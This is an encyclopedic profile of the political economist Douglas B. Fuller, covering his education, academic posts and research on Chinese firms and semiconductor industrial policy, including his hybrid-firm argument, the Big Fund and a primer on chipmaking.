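# Douglas B. Fuller: career and research on China's technology industries

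## Education, academic posts and field of research

Douglas B. Fuller is a political economist at Copenhagen Business School who studies firms, governments and technology in East Asia. Political economists study how politics and institutions shape economic outcomes, and the reverse. Fuller's main subject is technological upgrading, in which a firm or country moves to more demanding technical work, either by learning existing technology or by creating its own. Most of his writing concerns China, and the industry he writes about most often is semiconductors (computer chips).

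Scholars know him chiefly for *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016), a book about which Chinese firms manage to upgrade and why. *The Economist* and academic journals such as the *China Quarterly* reviewed it, according to *Douglas B. Fuller*, a staff profile from his earlier post at City University of Hong Kong. Newspaper readers are more likely to know him as a commentator on the American export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

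### Training

Fuller, who researches the chip industry, first studied history, taking a BA at Swarthmore College in 1992. He received an MA in East Asian studies from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1997 and a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 2005. His dissertation was called *Creating Ladders out of Chains*. In its acknowledgements, he credits Lillian Li's seminar at Swarthmore with introducing him to the academic study of China. John Zysman at Berkeley introduced him to comparative political economy, the study of how countries organise their economies differently, and persuaded him to pursue the doctorate. He arrived at MIT with only a "vague idea" of studying how China would cope with economic globalisation, and stayed for almost eight years.

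Suzanne Berger supervised Fuller's dissertation, and Richard Samuels and Edward Steinfeld were the other committee members. Samuels had written *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), a study of how Japan absorbed foreign technology and then built its own. Fuller cites it as the fullest account of the ideology behind that shift. His thesis examined the same problem in China's information technology industry and argued that the firms contributing most to upgrading there combined foreign finance with ethnic Chinese managers committed to the country.

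Fuller did the other half of his training at MIT's Industrial Performance Center, which studies how industries compete. Its director, Richard Lester, drew him into its projects, and Fuller came to regard it as his academic home as much as the political science department. There he worked closely with two professors of electrical engineering, Charles Sodini and Akintunde Akinwande, who, as he put it, taught him more about the industry "than I ever thought I wanted to know". This training was unusual for a political scientist, and it was useful because a scholar has to know which engineering tasks are hard to judge whether a Chinese firm has upgraded. The three men published an article together on chip design in 2017, twelve years after his dissertation.

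For fieldwork Fuller had bases at Tsinghua University in Beijing (he uses the spelling Qinghua), Fudan University in Shanghai and National Chengchi University in Taipei. The Industrial Performance Center, the Sloan Foundation and the Fulbright Program paid for the research, with the Taiwanese government as a co-sponsor of the Fulbright money. By the autumn of 2005 he had interviewed technology firms in Malaysia, Japan, Korea, Taiwan, China and the United States, according to the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford, APARC's *From California Dreaming to Silicon Success* (2005). (APARC is Stanford's Asia-Pacific Research Center.)

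### Academic posts

That talk came during his first job after MIT, which shorter biographies tend to leave out. APARC's *SPRIE selects inaugural postdoctoral fellows for 2005-2006 academic year* named Fuller and Xiaohong Quan of Berkeley as the first two fellows of a new programme on Greater China. SPRIE, the Stanford Project on Regions of Innovation and Entrepreneurship, studied semiconductors, wireless technology and software.

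He then moved to American University in Washington. In October 2006 the student newspaper, The Eagle, reported on a forum where he spoke about foreign and domestic firms in China. The report, *Chinese less efficient in comparison to foreign* (2006), describes him as an assistant professor in the School of International Service. He next worked in the Department of Management at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His time there must have been short, since he arrived at King's College London in January 2008, according to the author's note to *Innovation Policy and the Limits of Laissez-Faire*, a book he edited. At King's he was Lecturer of International Business and Comparative Management, and he still held that post when the book came out in 2010.

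The dates of Fuller's next two moves are less certain. He became a professor in the Department of Business Administration at Zhejiang University's School of Management, in Hangzhou. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives him that title on its speaker's page, *Douglas Fuller*, which lists one event, an August 2014 talk on the Chinese and Indian chip industries. He was still at Zhejiang after his book appeared in 2016, according to a Georgetown University biography, *Douglas Fuller*, that mentions the book. He then moved to City University of Hong Kong as an associate professor in the Department of Asian and International Studies. His profile there cites a review essay from 2020, so he was there in that year or later. The university now lists him as a former member of staff.

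Fuller was at Copenhagen Business School by June 2023, when he began coordinating a three-month project there (Copenhagen Business School, *Policy Brief*). *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry* (Kuo, 2023), an interview from that October, introduces him as an associate professor at the school. In late November 2026, his staff page still listed him as an associate professor, in the Department of International Economics, Government and Business (Copenhagen Business School, *Douglas Fuller*).

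### Present work and outside activities

In an older version of his Copenhagen Business School profile, Fuller describes his career as a study of "the interaction of firms, politics, and technological change in East Asia". He tends to ask where a company gets its money and what strategy it follows before asking how a government programme is likely to affect it. The current profile lists helping policymakers take corporate behaviour into account when they design technology policy as one of his aims.

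Since 2013 Fuller has organised a research network on globalisation and socio-economic development within the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics, an international scholarly association. Since 2024 he has advised the Technology Geopolitics Fellowship at the Takshashila Institution, a policy school and think tank in Bangalore. He also belongs to the China-in-Europe Research Network's working group on high technology and innovation.

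In 2023 Fuller joined the IC50 Committee, which brings Chinese and foreign semiconductor executives together for a yearly dialogue. JW Insights, a Chinese research firm that covers the chip industry, set up the committee. The seat gives Fuller regular contact with the people whose decisions he analyses, on both sides of the trade conflict. Readers of his commentary may want to know about that contact, though it is not evidence of bias toward either side.

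He also writes for governments. In April 2026 the China Knowledge Network, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs funds, published a report on China's own export controls by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues. It lists Fuller as an associate professor at Copenhagen Business School and sole author of the sixth chapter, on the role of corporations. He did not lead the project, and the authors, not the ministry, are responsible for the opinions.

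### Main publications

Fuller's first publication was an article in the journal *Industry and Innovation* in June 2003, when he was a doctoral student.

- 2005: *Creating Ladders out of Chains*, the MIT dissertation on technological development in China.
- 2008: *The Cross-strait Economic Relationship's Impact on Development in Taiwan and China*, an article on what economic integration did for each side.
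- 2010: *Innovation Policy and the Limits of Laissez-faire*, an edited volume on Hong Kong.
- 2010: *How law, politics and transnational networks affect technology entrepreneurship*, an article on venture capital in China.
- 2013: *Building Ladders out of Chains*, a journal article that develops the dissertation's theme.
- 2013: *Technology Transfer Between the US, China and Taiwan*, a volume edited with Murray Rubinstein.
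- 2014: *Chip Design in China and India*, an article comparing the two industries.
- 2016: *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*, his main book, with a further edition in 2019.
- 2017: *The Globalization of R&D's Implications for Technological Capabilities in MNC Home Countries*, with Akinwande and Sodini, on what moving chip design abroad does to the countries it leaves.
- 2020: *Manufacturing Discontent*, with Olivier Butzbach and Gerhard Schnyder, on multinational firms and the backlash against globalisation.
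- 2021: *China's Counter-strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, a policy analysis for *China Leadership Monitor*.
- 2026: *The Role of Corporations in China's Export Controls*, the chapter in the report by Qiao-Franco and colleagues.

### How firms design, make and package a chip

Much of this writing is about which steps of chip production a firm or country can carry out itself. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring that connects them. The largest processors have tens of billions of transistors or more.

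Chip production starts with design, when engineers describe in code what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a network of logic circuits, places each one on the silicon, routes the wires and checks that signals will arrive on time. The result is a set of geometric patterns, one for each layer of the chip. Nobody could draw billions of transistors by hand, so a firm without good EDA software cannot design the most advanced chips. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate the EDA market.

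A factory, or "fab", then builds up the patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. In his 2026 chapter, Fuller names deposition, lithography and etching as the three most critical steps. Deposition lays a very thin film of material over the wafer. Lithography prints the layer's pattern by shining light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. The fab repeats these steps for each layer, with other treatments in between, and process-control machines check for defects along the way. Processing a wafer can take months.

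Owning the right machines is not enough, because the process is so long. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step leaves it intact 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and the difference between those two yields can decide whether a factory makes money. Engineers raise the yield mostly by running wafers and finding the faults, which is slow.

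Packaging is the last step. Workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them, mount them on a base that connects them to the rest of a computer, and seal them. This used to be the simple part of chipmaking, but it has become more demanding as firms have begun to join several chips in one package, such as a processor with stacks of fast memory beside it.

One company can do all of this, and some do most of it. More often, firms in several countries divide the steps among themselves in a global value chain, so a country can be strong in one step and almost absent from the next. Nvidia in the United States and HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, design chips but do not run traditional fabs. They have relied on foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in mainland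 China. Foundries buy machines from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a more advanced process, with more transistors in the same area and less energy used per operation. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip, but it no longer does. On TSMC's 7 nm process, the closest wires are about 40 nm apart from centre to centre. Lithography is the main limit on moving to smaller nodes. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines in one pass. A foundry can reach 7 nm with DUV by patterning the same layer several times, but each extra pass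 takes time and increases the risk of defects.

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on these chips because it needs so much arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 475 years to do this, and ten thousand working in parallel would need about 17 days. Chips from an older node can do the same calculations, but a developer needs more of them and more electricity, and has to move more data between them. Fast memory also matters because a processor is idle until its data arrives.

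Governments have tried to change who holds which link in this chain through industrial policy, which includes subsidies, state investment and other measures to build up chosen industries. China's best-known instrument in chips is the Big Fund, a national investment fund that the state has raised in tranches since 2014. Fuller writes that the second tranche, in July 2019, directed relatively more money to makers of chipmaking equipment. New tax incentives for the same firms followed in August 2020. The third tranche, launched in 2024, came to 344 billion yuan for local alternatives to foreign machines and for chip factories.

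## Hybrid firms: the argument of the dissertation and the 2016 book

By the early 2000s, engineers in China were designing chips, mobile phones and notebook-computer software at a level few developing countries could match. Yet the country's state banks lent mainly to politically connected firms, which wasted much of the money. Fuller opens *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016) by asking how a country with a "spectacularly inefficient financial system" produced vibrant high-tech firms. He argues, as he had in his 2005 dissertation, that the firms doing the most for Chinese technology got their money from abroad.

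Fuller drew the contrast from two chip factories. In July 1998 he went to Wuxi to see Huajing, a state-owned firm with a new plant and technology from the American company Lucent. MIT professors who had visited six months earlier had found the plant empty because its managers did not know what to make. Fuller went home thinking that the Chinese chip industry was "stillborn". Almost three years later he visited a muddy building site where engineers from TSMC, UMC (another large Taiwanese foundry) and Texas Instruments were starting SMIC. By 2002 SMIC's factory was running, and the electrical engineers he brought from MIT were impressed. Huajing had also had money and foreign know-how, so neither could fully explain the difference.

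### Four kinds of firm

Fuller sorts technology firms in China by who finances them and whether they are committed to building technology there.

| Type of firm | Finance | Committed to China? | Contribution Fuller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-favoured domestic | State loans and purchases on easy terms | Yes, but easy money removes the incentive | Low |
| Neglected domestic | Little or none | Yes, but cannot afford the work | Low |
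| Ordinary multinational | Foreign, on harder terms | No | Low to moderate |
| Hybrid | Foreign, on harder terms | Yes | High |

Fuller does not classify firms by legal ownership alone. He counts Lenovo, which many writers called private, as state-favoured because of the support it received. Some hybrid firms are start-ups that Chinese engineers founded on returning from abroad. Others are established companies from Taiwan or Hong Kong that made the mainland a main base for their technical work.

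### The argument

Fuller assumes that upgrading requires a source of technology, disciplined finance and a motive to do the work locally. In China the technology came mostly through returnees. Much of an engineer's knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and not written in any manual, so a firm that buys a machine may still need someone to show its staff how to use it. Every type of firm except neglected domestic firms could hire returnees.

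State-favoured firms fail on finance. They expect a rescue if they fail, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint, so they have little reason to use money well. Fuller concludes that firms with this safety net do sometimes take technical risks, but manage them badly. Easy money makes them inefficient at everything, including research, and guaranteed state orders let them profit from the skills they already have. Where officials run the firm, they also want it to look large and modern, so they buy equipment and neglect training. Fuller cites an estimate by Wu Renhong that Chinese state firms spent one dollar on learning to use a technology for every ten they spent acquiring it, the reverse of the ratio in Japan and Korea.

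Lenovo is one of his fullest examples. Then called Legend, it began with a Chinese-language card for personal computers that came out of a state research institute. It later became the world's fifth-largest supplier of motherboards, computers' main circuit boards. The state's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 1994 to 31 per cent in 1996. In 1995 Lenovo pushed out Ni Guangnan, the engineer behind nearly all its technical achievements, after he and the chief executive disagreed about investing in technology. By 2001 it was looking outside the company for up-to-date motherboard designs.

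The timing fits Fuller's explanation, but it also fits an ordinary business decision to leave a market that Taiwanese firms led. Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer division and by 2013 was the world's largest PC maker, which is hard to reconcile with the incapable firm Fuller described in 2005. He could reply that he was measuring Lenovo's contribution to skills in China, and that the research centre it bought from IBM was in North Carolina.

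Multinationals have the disciplined finance, and competition forces them to improve their technology, but nothing forces them to do it in China. Fuller cites Patel and Pavitt's finding that large multinationals kept more than 87 per cent of their research at home. He also describes one of the world's largest phone makers, which he does not name. The ethnic Chinese head of its handset business in China built up a Beijing centre that designed new phones and trained local engineers. Headquarters then cut its range to between three and five new products a year and moved the design work back to the home country, even though China supplied more than a fifth of the company's revenue. The executive left, raised money from a Taiwanese investor and founded a hybrid firm, a phone design company near Shanghai, with a team from the Beijing centre.

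Hybrids therefore meet all three requirements, and Fuller calls their use of foreign finance "importing" institutions. A government that copies a foreign institution, such as an American-style stock exchange, has to make its own version work with its courts and officials. When a firm imports an institution, the bank or fund stays abroad and its rules reach China through the firm it finances. Every firm Fuller found with foreign venture capital had an investor on its board. One venture fund in Shanghai refused to back any company more than three hours away by car because its staff wanted to help manage the companies it funded.

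The Chinese government made this possible partly by accident. It opened four special economic zones in 1979, other localities demanded the same privileges, and by the late 1990s foreigners commonly owned their Chinese subsidiaries outright and financed them from abroad. Fuller argues that they benefited from having little access to the state banks.

Fuller's position differs from each of the main theories of development he discusses. Followers of the Washington Consensus, the programme of free trade and private enterprise associated with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, would credit China's market institutions. But China protected intellectual property poorly, which should have mattered a great deal in information technology. Theorists of state-led development, such as Chalmers Johnson on Japan and Alice Amsden on Korea, credit governments that support firms and demand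 results in return. Fuller thinks that Chinese officials could support firms but could not hold them to results. The *China Quarterly* review of *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* presents globalisation as his alternative to the choice between state and market.

Fuller is closest to writers such as AnnaLee Saxenian, who are optimistic about global networks of engineers. He agrees that returnees bring the knowledge but denies that they are enough. Surveys from 1992, 1995 and 1998 found slightly more of them joining domestic companies than foreign ones, yet the domestic companies upgraded less. Fuller also follows a consultant whom Lucent had assigned to teach chip design and management skills to Huajing. The consultant achieved little there, then successfully trained chip engineers at two foreign-financed firms, one of them his own start-up. This is only one career, but it is useful because his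 knowledge stayed much the same while his employer changed.

### What Fuller measured and found

For the dissertation, Fuller drew on 323 interviews, two-thirds of them from 2001 and 2002. He spoke to 152 people in foreign businesses, 80 in domestic ones and 81 in government, with a few from universities and non-governmental organisations. Because technology companies tend to boast, he checked their claims with suppliers, customers and venture capitalists. Taiwanese manufacturers, for instance, knew which parts of a notebook computer the Chinese brands could not design themselves.

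A firm counted as contributing to China's upgrading if it met four conditions:

1. Its technology in China was ahead of what was widely available there.
2. It was not slipping further behind the world's best. Fuller also compared it with firms in other developing countries.
3. It had a reasonable chance of selling the results at a profit. This excluded any firm that consistently sold more than half its output to the Chinese state.
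4. It passed skills to local engineers or suppliers and came to rely on them for some of the work.

He applied these to two case studies. The first covered finished IT products (computers, phones and telecommunications equipment). In it he also graded research on a four-stage scale adapted from Amsden and Tschang: basic research, applied research that leads to new products, detailed design, and final development for manufacture. He then counted the US patents granted up to January 2005 for work done in China.

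| Type of firm | Research engineers in China | Most advanced work | US patents from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 4,975 in eight firms | Applied research in all eight, basic research in three | 503 |
| Ordinary multinational | 15,040 | Detailed design, except at Microsoft, which did applied research | About 100 |
| Domestic | 3,400 on a generous count | Detailed design | Fewer than 50 |

American patents were a sensible choice because Chinese patents are a poor guide to invention. Tylecote (2017), reviewing *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* for the *China Journal*, retells the book's account of how officials inflated the number of filings. A national strategy called for two million patent filings a year by 2015, up from 1.2 million in 2010. China reached that target in 2012 with the help of subsidies for applicants and targets for local governments.

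The gap between foreign-financed and domestic firms is wide on every measure in the table. The comparison between hybrids and multinationals is less clear, because multinationals trained three times as many engineers but hybrids trained theirs to do harder work. Fuller gives no way to weigh the number of engineers against the difficulty of their work. His hybrid totals depend heavily on a few companies. One Taiwanese conglomerate employed 3,000 of the 4,975 engineers. Hon Hai, the electronics manufacturer better known as Foxconn, held 355 of the 503 patents, and Inventec, a Taiwanese computer maker, held another 78. Without those two, the hybrids have 70 patents, fewer than the multinationals.

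The share of a company's inventions made in China is a better sign of commitment. About 40 per cent of Inventec's American patents and 14 per cent of Hon Hai's came from China. Among multinationals, Microsoft had the highest share of any size, at just over 1 per cent.

China benefited from these firms mostly through what their engineers learned, and far less through local suppliers. Fuller cites a survey by Yang and Hsia of 28 Taiwanese manufacturers around Suzhou, in which mainland firms provided an average of 6.6 per cent of the value of the products, and only 3 per cent for notebook computers.

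In the second case study, on chips, Fuller found that almost all upgrading had taken place in hybrids, and he considered this stronger evidence for hybrids than the IT products case. Many economists would have expected the opposite because they assumed that foreign-financed companies would keep their most advanced technology at home.

### Does shared ethnicity explain commitment?

The weakest step in Fuller's argument is his use of ethnicity to explain a firm's commitment to China, because ethnicity is also part of how he defines that commitment. He looked for three signs that a firm had made China its base: it described its strategy that way, its senior managers worked there, and its managers or owners were ethnic Chinese. A start-up had to show two of the three. An established Taiwanese or Hong Kong firm could keep its headquarters at home if it described a strategy for "Greater China".

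Fuller's classification is not circular in practice, because he allowed firms without ethnic Chinese managers to qualify on the remaining criteria, and none did. He found no ordinary multinational that described China as its base. But the correlation between having ethnic Chinese managers and meeting the other criteria could have several causes. These managers may have found China easier to operate in, wanted to help the country, or believed that it offered advantages, whether or not it did. Fuller does not choose between these explanations. He avoided asking about nationalism, which he thought a sensitive subject for a foreigner to raise, though some people brought it up themselves.

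Taiwanese companies make a good comparison because their managers share an ethnicity but behave differently. Fuller classes UMC as a hybrid but describes TSMC, its larger rival, as quite hostile to China. Among Taiwan's notebook makers, the one that set out to build "twin towers" in Taiwan and China had its engineers in China write the whole software system inside its computers. The others had nothing comparable there. Fuller accepts that ethnicity cannot explain these differences. Strategy can, but the dissertation has no general explanation for why some companies chose this strategy and others did not.

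The motive affects how long the commitment lasts. A manager who builds a laboratory in China out of patriotism may keep it open when wages rise, while one who builds it there because the language and customs are familiar may move it once somewhere else is cheap enough to outweigh the inconvenience.

### Huawei and ZTE

Huawei is the hardest firm to fit into Fuller's categories. In 2005 he listed Huawei and ZTE, which both make telecommunications equipment in Shenzhen, as domestic firms and SMIC as a hybrid. Huawei and ZTE sold mainly to state-owned phone companies. Their executives also sat on the committees that tested imported equipment for the Chinese market, which gave the two firms a chance to study foreign competitors' products. Other Chinese manufacturers had the same privileges and did much less with them. Julong, the largest of these in 1997, had negligible sales by 2003, when Huawei's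 revenue was 31.7 billion yuan and ZTE's was 17.0 billion.

Fuller doubted the view of George Gilboy, another scholar of Chinese industry, that Huawei owed its success to its political connections. ZTE was state-owned and had powerful patrons of its own, and the head of Datang, a weaker competitor, had a military background, as did Huawei's founder. Huawei's competitors also told Fuller that the government helped all of them about equally.

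Huawei and ZTE differed more clearly in their customers. In 2004 Huawei made 40 per cent of its sales abroad, while the Chinese state bought 85 to 88 per cent of what ZTE produced. Fuller drew a similar contrast when he presented the 2016 book at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *The Political Economy of China's Technological Development*, a summary from the university's Center for the Study of Contemporary China. He said Huawei had relied less on the state and gone international earlier, while keeping its technology work in China.

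In 2005 he had been much less impressed. He judged that Huawei's 3,000 or so design engineers did detailed design at best, working from other companies' products, and he suspected that state orders might be paying for exports sold below cost. Huawei also failed his test of commercial viability because the state still bought 60 per cent of its output. That judgement looks poor in hindsight. By 2008 Huawei was filing more international patent applications than any other company, and it later became the largest maker of telecommunications equipment.

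One could amend the theory to say that foreign customers disciplined Huawei much as foreign investors disciplined the hybrids. This is plausible, and Fuller's later emphasis on early internationalisation supports it. But then discipline need not come through finance, and a domestic firm with plenty of state support can become a leader in its industry, which the four types of 2005 hardly allowed for.

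### Where hybrids work, and whether they last

Fuller thinks hybrids can succeed only in some industries. In *Building Ladders out of Chains* (2013), he argued that they do best in technology-intensive industries where many firms divide up the value chain and "clockspeeds" are fast (products and skills soon go out of date). He reported patent data showing that hybrids outperformed other firms in general, and especially in industries with these features.

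This is because most hybrids are small. A start-up can design one component if it can buy the rest and hire another firm to do the manufacturing, and when knowledge becomes outdated quickly, an older competitor's experience matters less. Fuller wrote in the dissertation that without this division of labour, he would expect much less upgrading from firms of every type. Chip design fits this description well, but a foundry fits it less well because it needs far more capital than a few returnees can usually raise.

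Tylecote agrees that hybrids are better managed than state-controlled firms, but doubts that they can make up for everyone else's failures. He points out that a hybrid must earn serious money or it will collapse or come under state control. By 2017, this seemed to him to have happened to most of the chip companies Fuller had praised. The internet companies Alibaba and Tencent were thriving hybrids, but Tylecote attributed their success to protection from foreign competition. If he is right, foreign finance and local commitment alone were not enough, and some of the credit Fuller gives to investors belongs to government policy.

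SMIC shows how a hybrid can change. In 2008 Datang, a state company whose technical abilities Fuller had called weak, became its largest shareholder. SMIC left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019 and listed its shares in Shanghai the next year. Since January 2025 American rules have barred US investors from funding Chinese companies that make advanced chips, so a similar firm founded now could not raise funds as SMIC did. By Fuller's criteria, a hybrid that comes to depend on state money becomes a state-favoured firm. He reported in 2005 that the few foreign firms that had done this had stopped upgrading.

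Fuller's argument does not require the disciplined investor to be foreign, however. His examples of finance that worked include Taiwan's state banks, which lent sparingly, and Korea's, which lent generously while the government watched the borrowers closely. He looked to foreign investors because he thought Chinese banks and officials would not let a favoured company fail. If they began to let such companies fail, Chinese chip firms could be as disciplined as hybrids without foreign money.

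## Research on industrial policy and chips in China, India, Taiwan and Hong Kong

In much of his work since the dissertation, Fuller asks when state support builds technological capability and when it only adds output. For most of his career, he has concluded that in China it mainly added output. A government can usually increase chip production within a few years by paying for a factory and equipping it with proven machines. Making better chips is harder, because engineers have to solve problems that their suppliers have not already solved, and a subsidy may weaken their employer's incentive to try.

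### More chips, limited catch-up

According to Georgetown University, Fuller presented a paper there that used trade and industry data to test statistically whether China's main chip policies of this century, including the "Mega Project" of 2014, had raised investment in capital equipment, total production, export volumes and relative export prices. Of these four outcomes, price comes closest to measuring quality, because buyers pay more for advanced chips than for simple ones. The evidence fitted the critics' view of these policies as capital-intensive plans that induce more production without much catch-up.

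He used two methods. An interrupted time series extends the trend from before a policy and checks whether the later figures depart from it. A difference-in-differences estimate also needs a comparison group that the policy did not affect:

effect = (China after − China before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If Chinese output grew by 40 per cent after a policy and the comparison group's by 25 per cent, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. This assumes that Chinese output would have grown as much as the comparison group's without the policy, which is a strong assumption because chip prices swing widely and countries sell different mixes of chips.

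Export prices are also an imperfect guide to what Chinese companies can do. Foreign companies own much of the chipmaking capacity in China, so national export figures cover Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an as well as SMIC's factories. They leave out advanced chips made in China and sold to Chinese customers.

In *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* (2019), Fuller reached a similar conclusion by comparing types of firm. The chapter appeared in a volume on China's electricity and telecom industries edited by Loren Brandt and Thomas Rawski. The state had spent money on technical education and steered investment, orders and imported technology towards domestic firms, most of them state-owned. These firms generally failed to become technologically dynamic, and only the hybrids made substantial advances. Fuller thought the industry was locked into growing output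 with low financial returns and limited improvement in quality.

Fuller therefore judges catch-up by profits and distance from the technological frontier as well as by size. *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (Fuller 2021) shows that China's chip industry was sizeable but still behind the frontier. China had 12 to 13 per cent of the world's fabrication capacity, and its design firms made up 15 per cent of the global design sector. But SMIC was still expanding its 14 nm line to 15,000 wafers a month, while TSMC could already process 120,000 at 7 nm and 50,000 at 5 nm. Only a tenth of SMIC's production was at 28 nm or below.

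In *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, Rho, Lee and Kim (2015) explained the same gap differently, by the nature of the technology and its market. Innovations in chips come often and build on earlier ones, which favours companies that already have experience. The market for standard chips is also highly integrated, so a newcomer cannot easily start in a protected segment. This explains well why every Chinese firm trailed TSMC, but less well why hybrids did better than state-owned firms, since both faced the same technology and world market.

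### Why the state kept spending

Fuller's political explanation begins with techno-nationalism, the wish to be independent of foreign technology. In his 2021 article, he argues that Chinese leaders always had this wish, but that two things often restrained it outside defence. China was too far behind technologically to do without foreign products, and those products were usually better and cheaper than what Chinese suppliers could offer at first.

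Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, who led China from 2002–03 to 2012–13, had already begun to push against these restraints. Their 2006 plan called for "indigenous innovation". Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, trace this policy to officials' belief that China had gained all it could by trading access to its market for foreign firms' technology. The gap had narrowed under Xi Jinping. Fuller thinks that Xi's confidence in China's rise encouraged more ambitious policies, which provoked Washington. When the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, foreign supply no longer looked reliable.

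This explains why the ambition grew. Butzbach, Fuller and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation for why so much money went to firms that made poor use of it. In *State-Owned Enterprises as Institutional Actors in Contemporary Capitalism and Beyond*, they argue that the top managers of state-owned companies have their own goals and some freedom to pursue them, and can even reshape the rules they work under. That freedom varies with the country, the industry and how the state supervises its companies. A ministry may therefore own a chip company and still be unable to make it do difficult research.

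A government seeking security may willingly lose money on a factory that protects it from an embargo, so low profits do not necessarily mean the policy has failed. Fuller's finding on technology is stronger evidence of failure, because a country that cannot make the chips it needs is still exposed to an embargo, however many simpler chips it makes.

### The Big Fund

The Big Fund, which finances the 2014 Mega Project, has grown with each tranche.

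| Launched | Approximate size | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $20 billion | Chip design and factories |
| 2019 | $29 billion (204.2 billion yuan) | A larger share for equipment and EDA software |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion (344 billion yuan) | Equipment, materials and factories, with money concentrated on fewer firms |

The first figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted on an industry forum, *China sets up new $29 billion semiconductor fund*, which put the second tranche about $9 billion above the first. Lim (2024) gives the dollar value of the third in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*.

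Equipment and materials received only 4.2 per cent of the $20 billion first tranche, or about $840 million. The fund divided this among 14 companies, an average of $60 million each over several years, which was a small amount for firms trying to replace some of the most complicated machines in the world. Fuller attributes the change in 2019 to the American action against Huawei. Washington had imposed 25 per cent tariffs on Chinese chips in 2018 and briefly threatened ZTE's survival, but neither had led Beijing to make a new push for independence from American chip technology.

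The second tranche was also meant to concentrate the money more. In EDA software, the fund invested 20 times as much in Giga-da as it had previously put into Huada Empyrean. Huada Empyrean was the only Chinese supplier with tools for the whole design process, and only for some analogue chips. The increase was from a low base, and Chinese EDA companies together had sales of $77 million in 2019, about a tenth of their home market.

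Even the full Big Fund is modest by the standards of the industry. TSMC alone planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021, more than the fund's entire first tranche. But Fuller notes that local state funds provided more money than the Big Fund during the years of the first tranche. Judging the policy's value for money by the Big Fund's budget alone would therefore make it look much cheaper than it was.

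The third tranche has continued to back suppliers. DIGITIMES, a trade paper, reported 2025 investments in Piotech Jianke, which makes machines for bonding chips together, and in the materials company Nantong Crystal. In March 2026 it reported that the Big Fund was backing a $362 million investment in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots. Robots use many chips, but it is hard to see how the investment helps a foundry reach a smaller node.

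### Multinationals and China's neighbours

Fuller has also studied how countries learn from multinationals that do engineering within their borders. *Chip Design in China and India* (2014) compares the roles of multinationals and industry structure in each country's development. Chip design is useful for this comparison because neither country could get ahead in it simply by paying for a fab.

In 2017, Fuller, Akinwande and Sodini asked how moving design work abroad affects the countries it leaves. Young engineers learn on routine projects, so a country that sends those projects abroad may later lack experienced designers. Alternatively, the move may free engineers at home for harder work and make the company's research budget go further. *Manufacturing Discontent* (2020) examines the politics of such moves. It connects the backlash against globalisation in rich countries to their national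 institutions and their multinationals' strategies, whereas other accounts often consider only trade.

The 2013 volume on technology transfer uses Taiwan to argue that multinationals can help a poorer economy develop. Engineers returning from abroad brought knowledge, and the government worked to obtain technology from foreign firms. Hong Kong's government, by contrast, is known for leaving business alone. The 2010 volume on Hong Kong examines how far such a government can support innovation and compares its policy with those of other places.

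Fuller does not think a successful policy has to continue indefinitely. He called his chapter on Taiwanese industrial policy under President Ma Ying-jiu "The Drift". A later chapter covers 2016 to 2020, when TSMC needed little government direction, and is titled "The Increasing Irrelevance of Industrial Policy in Taiwan".

Fuller published an article in the January 2024 issue of *Competition and Change* (volume 28, issue 1, pages 144–164) and a chapter that year in a book on Chinese politics under Xi, both listed by Copenhagen Business School.

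### Waste as a way of choosing winners

Fuller's critics can accept that China wasted a lot of money and still think the policy worked. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, report that many Chinese analysts regard overcapacity as "intentional inefficiency". Local governments finance rival chip companies, the companies compete fiercely, and the weaker ones disappear. The central government then concentrates its support on the survivors. On this view, paying for three half-empty factories may be reasonable if it produces one company that can compete anywhere, and an assessment made halfway through would include the spending before the benefit had appeared.

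Schindowski and colleagues use Chinese policy documents to describe a similar mechanism. Firms compete for state-controlled resources "in a tournament-like system", and winners gain preferential access to several of them at once, such as capital, land and energy. The paper does not estimate whether the programmes work, so it is better evidence of their design than of their results.

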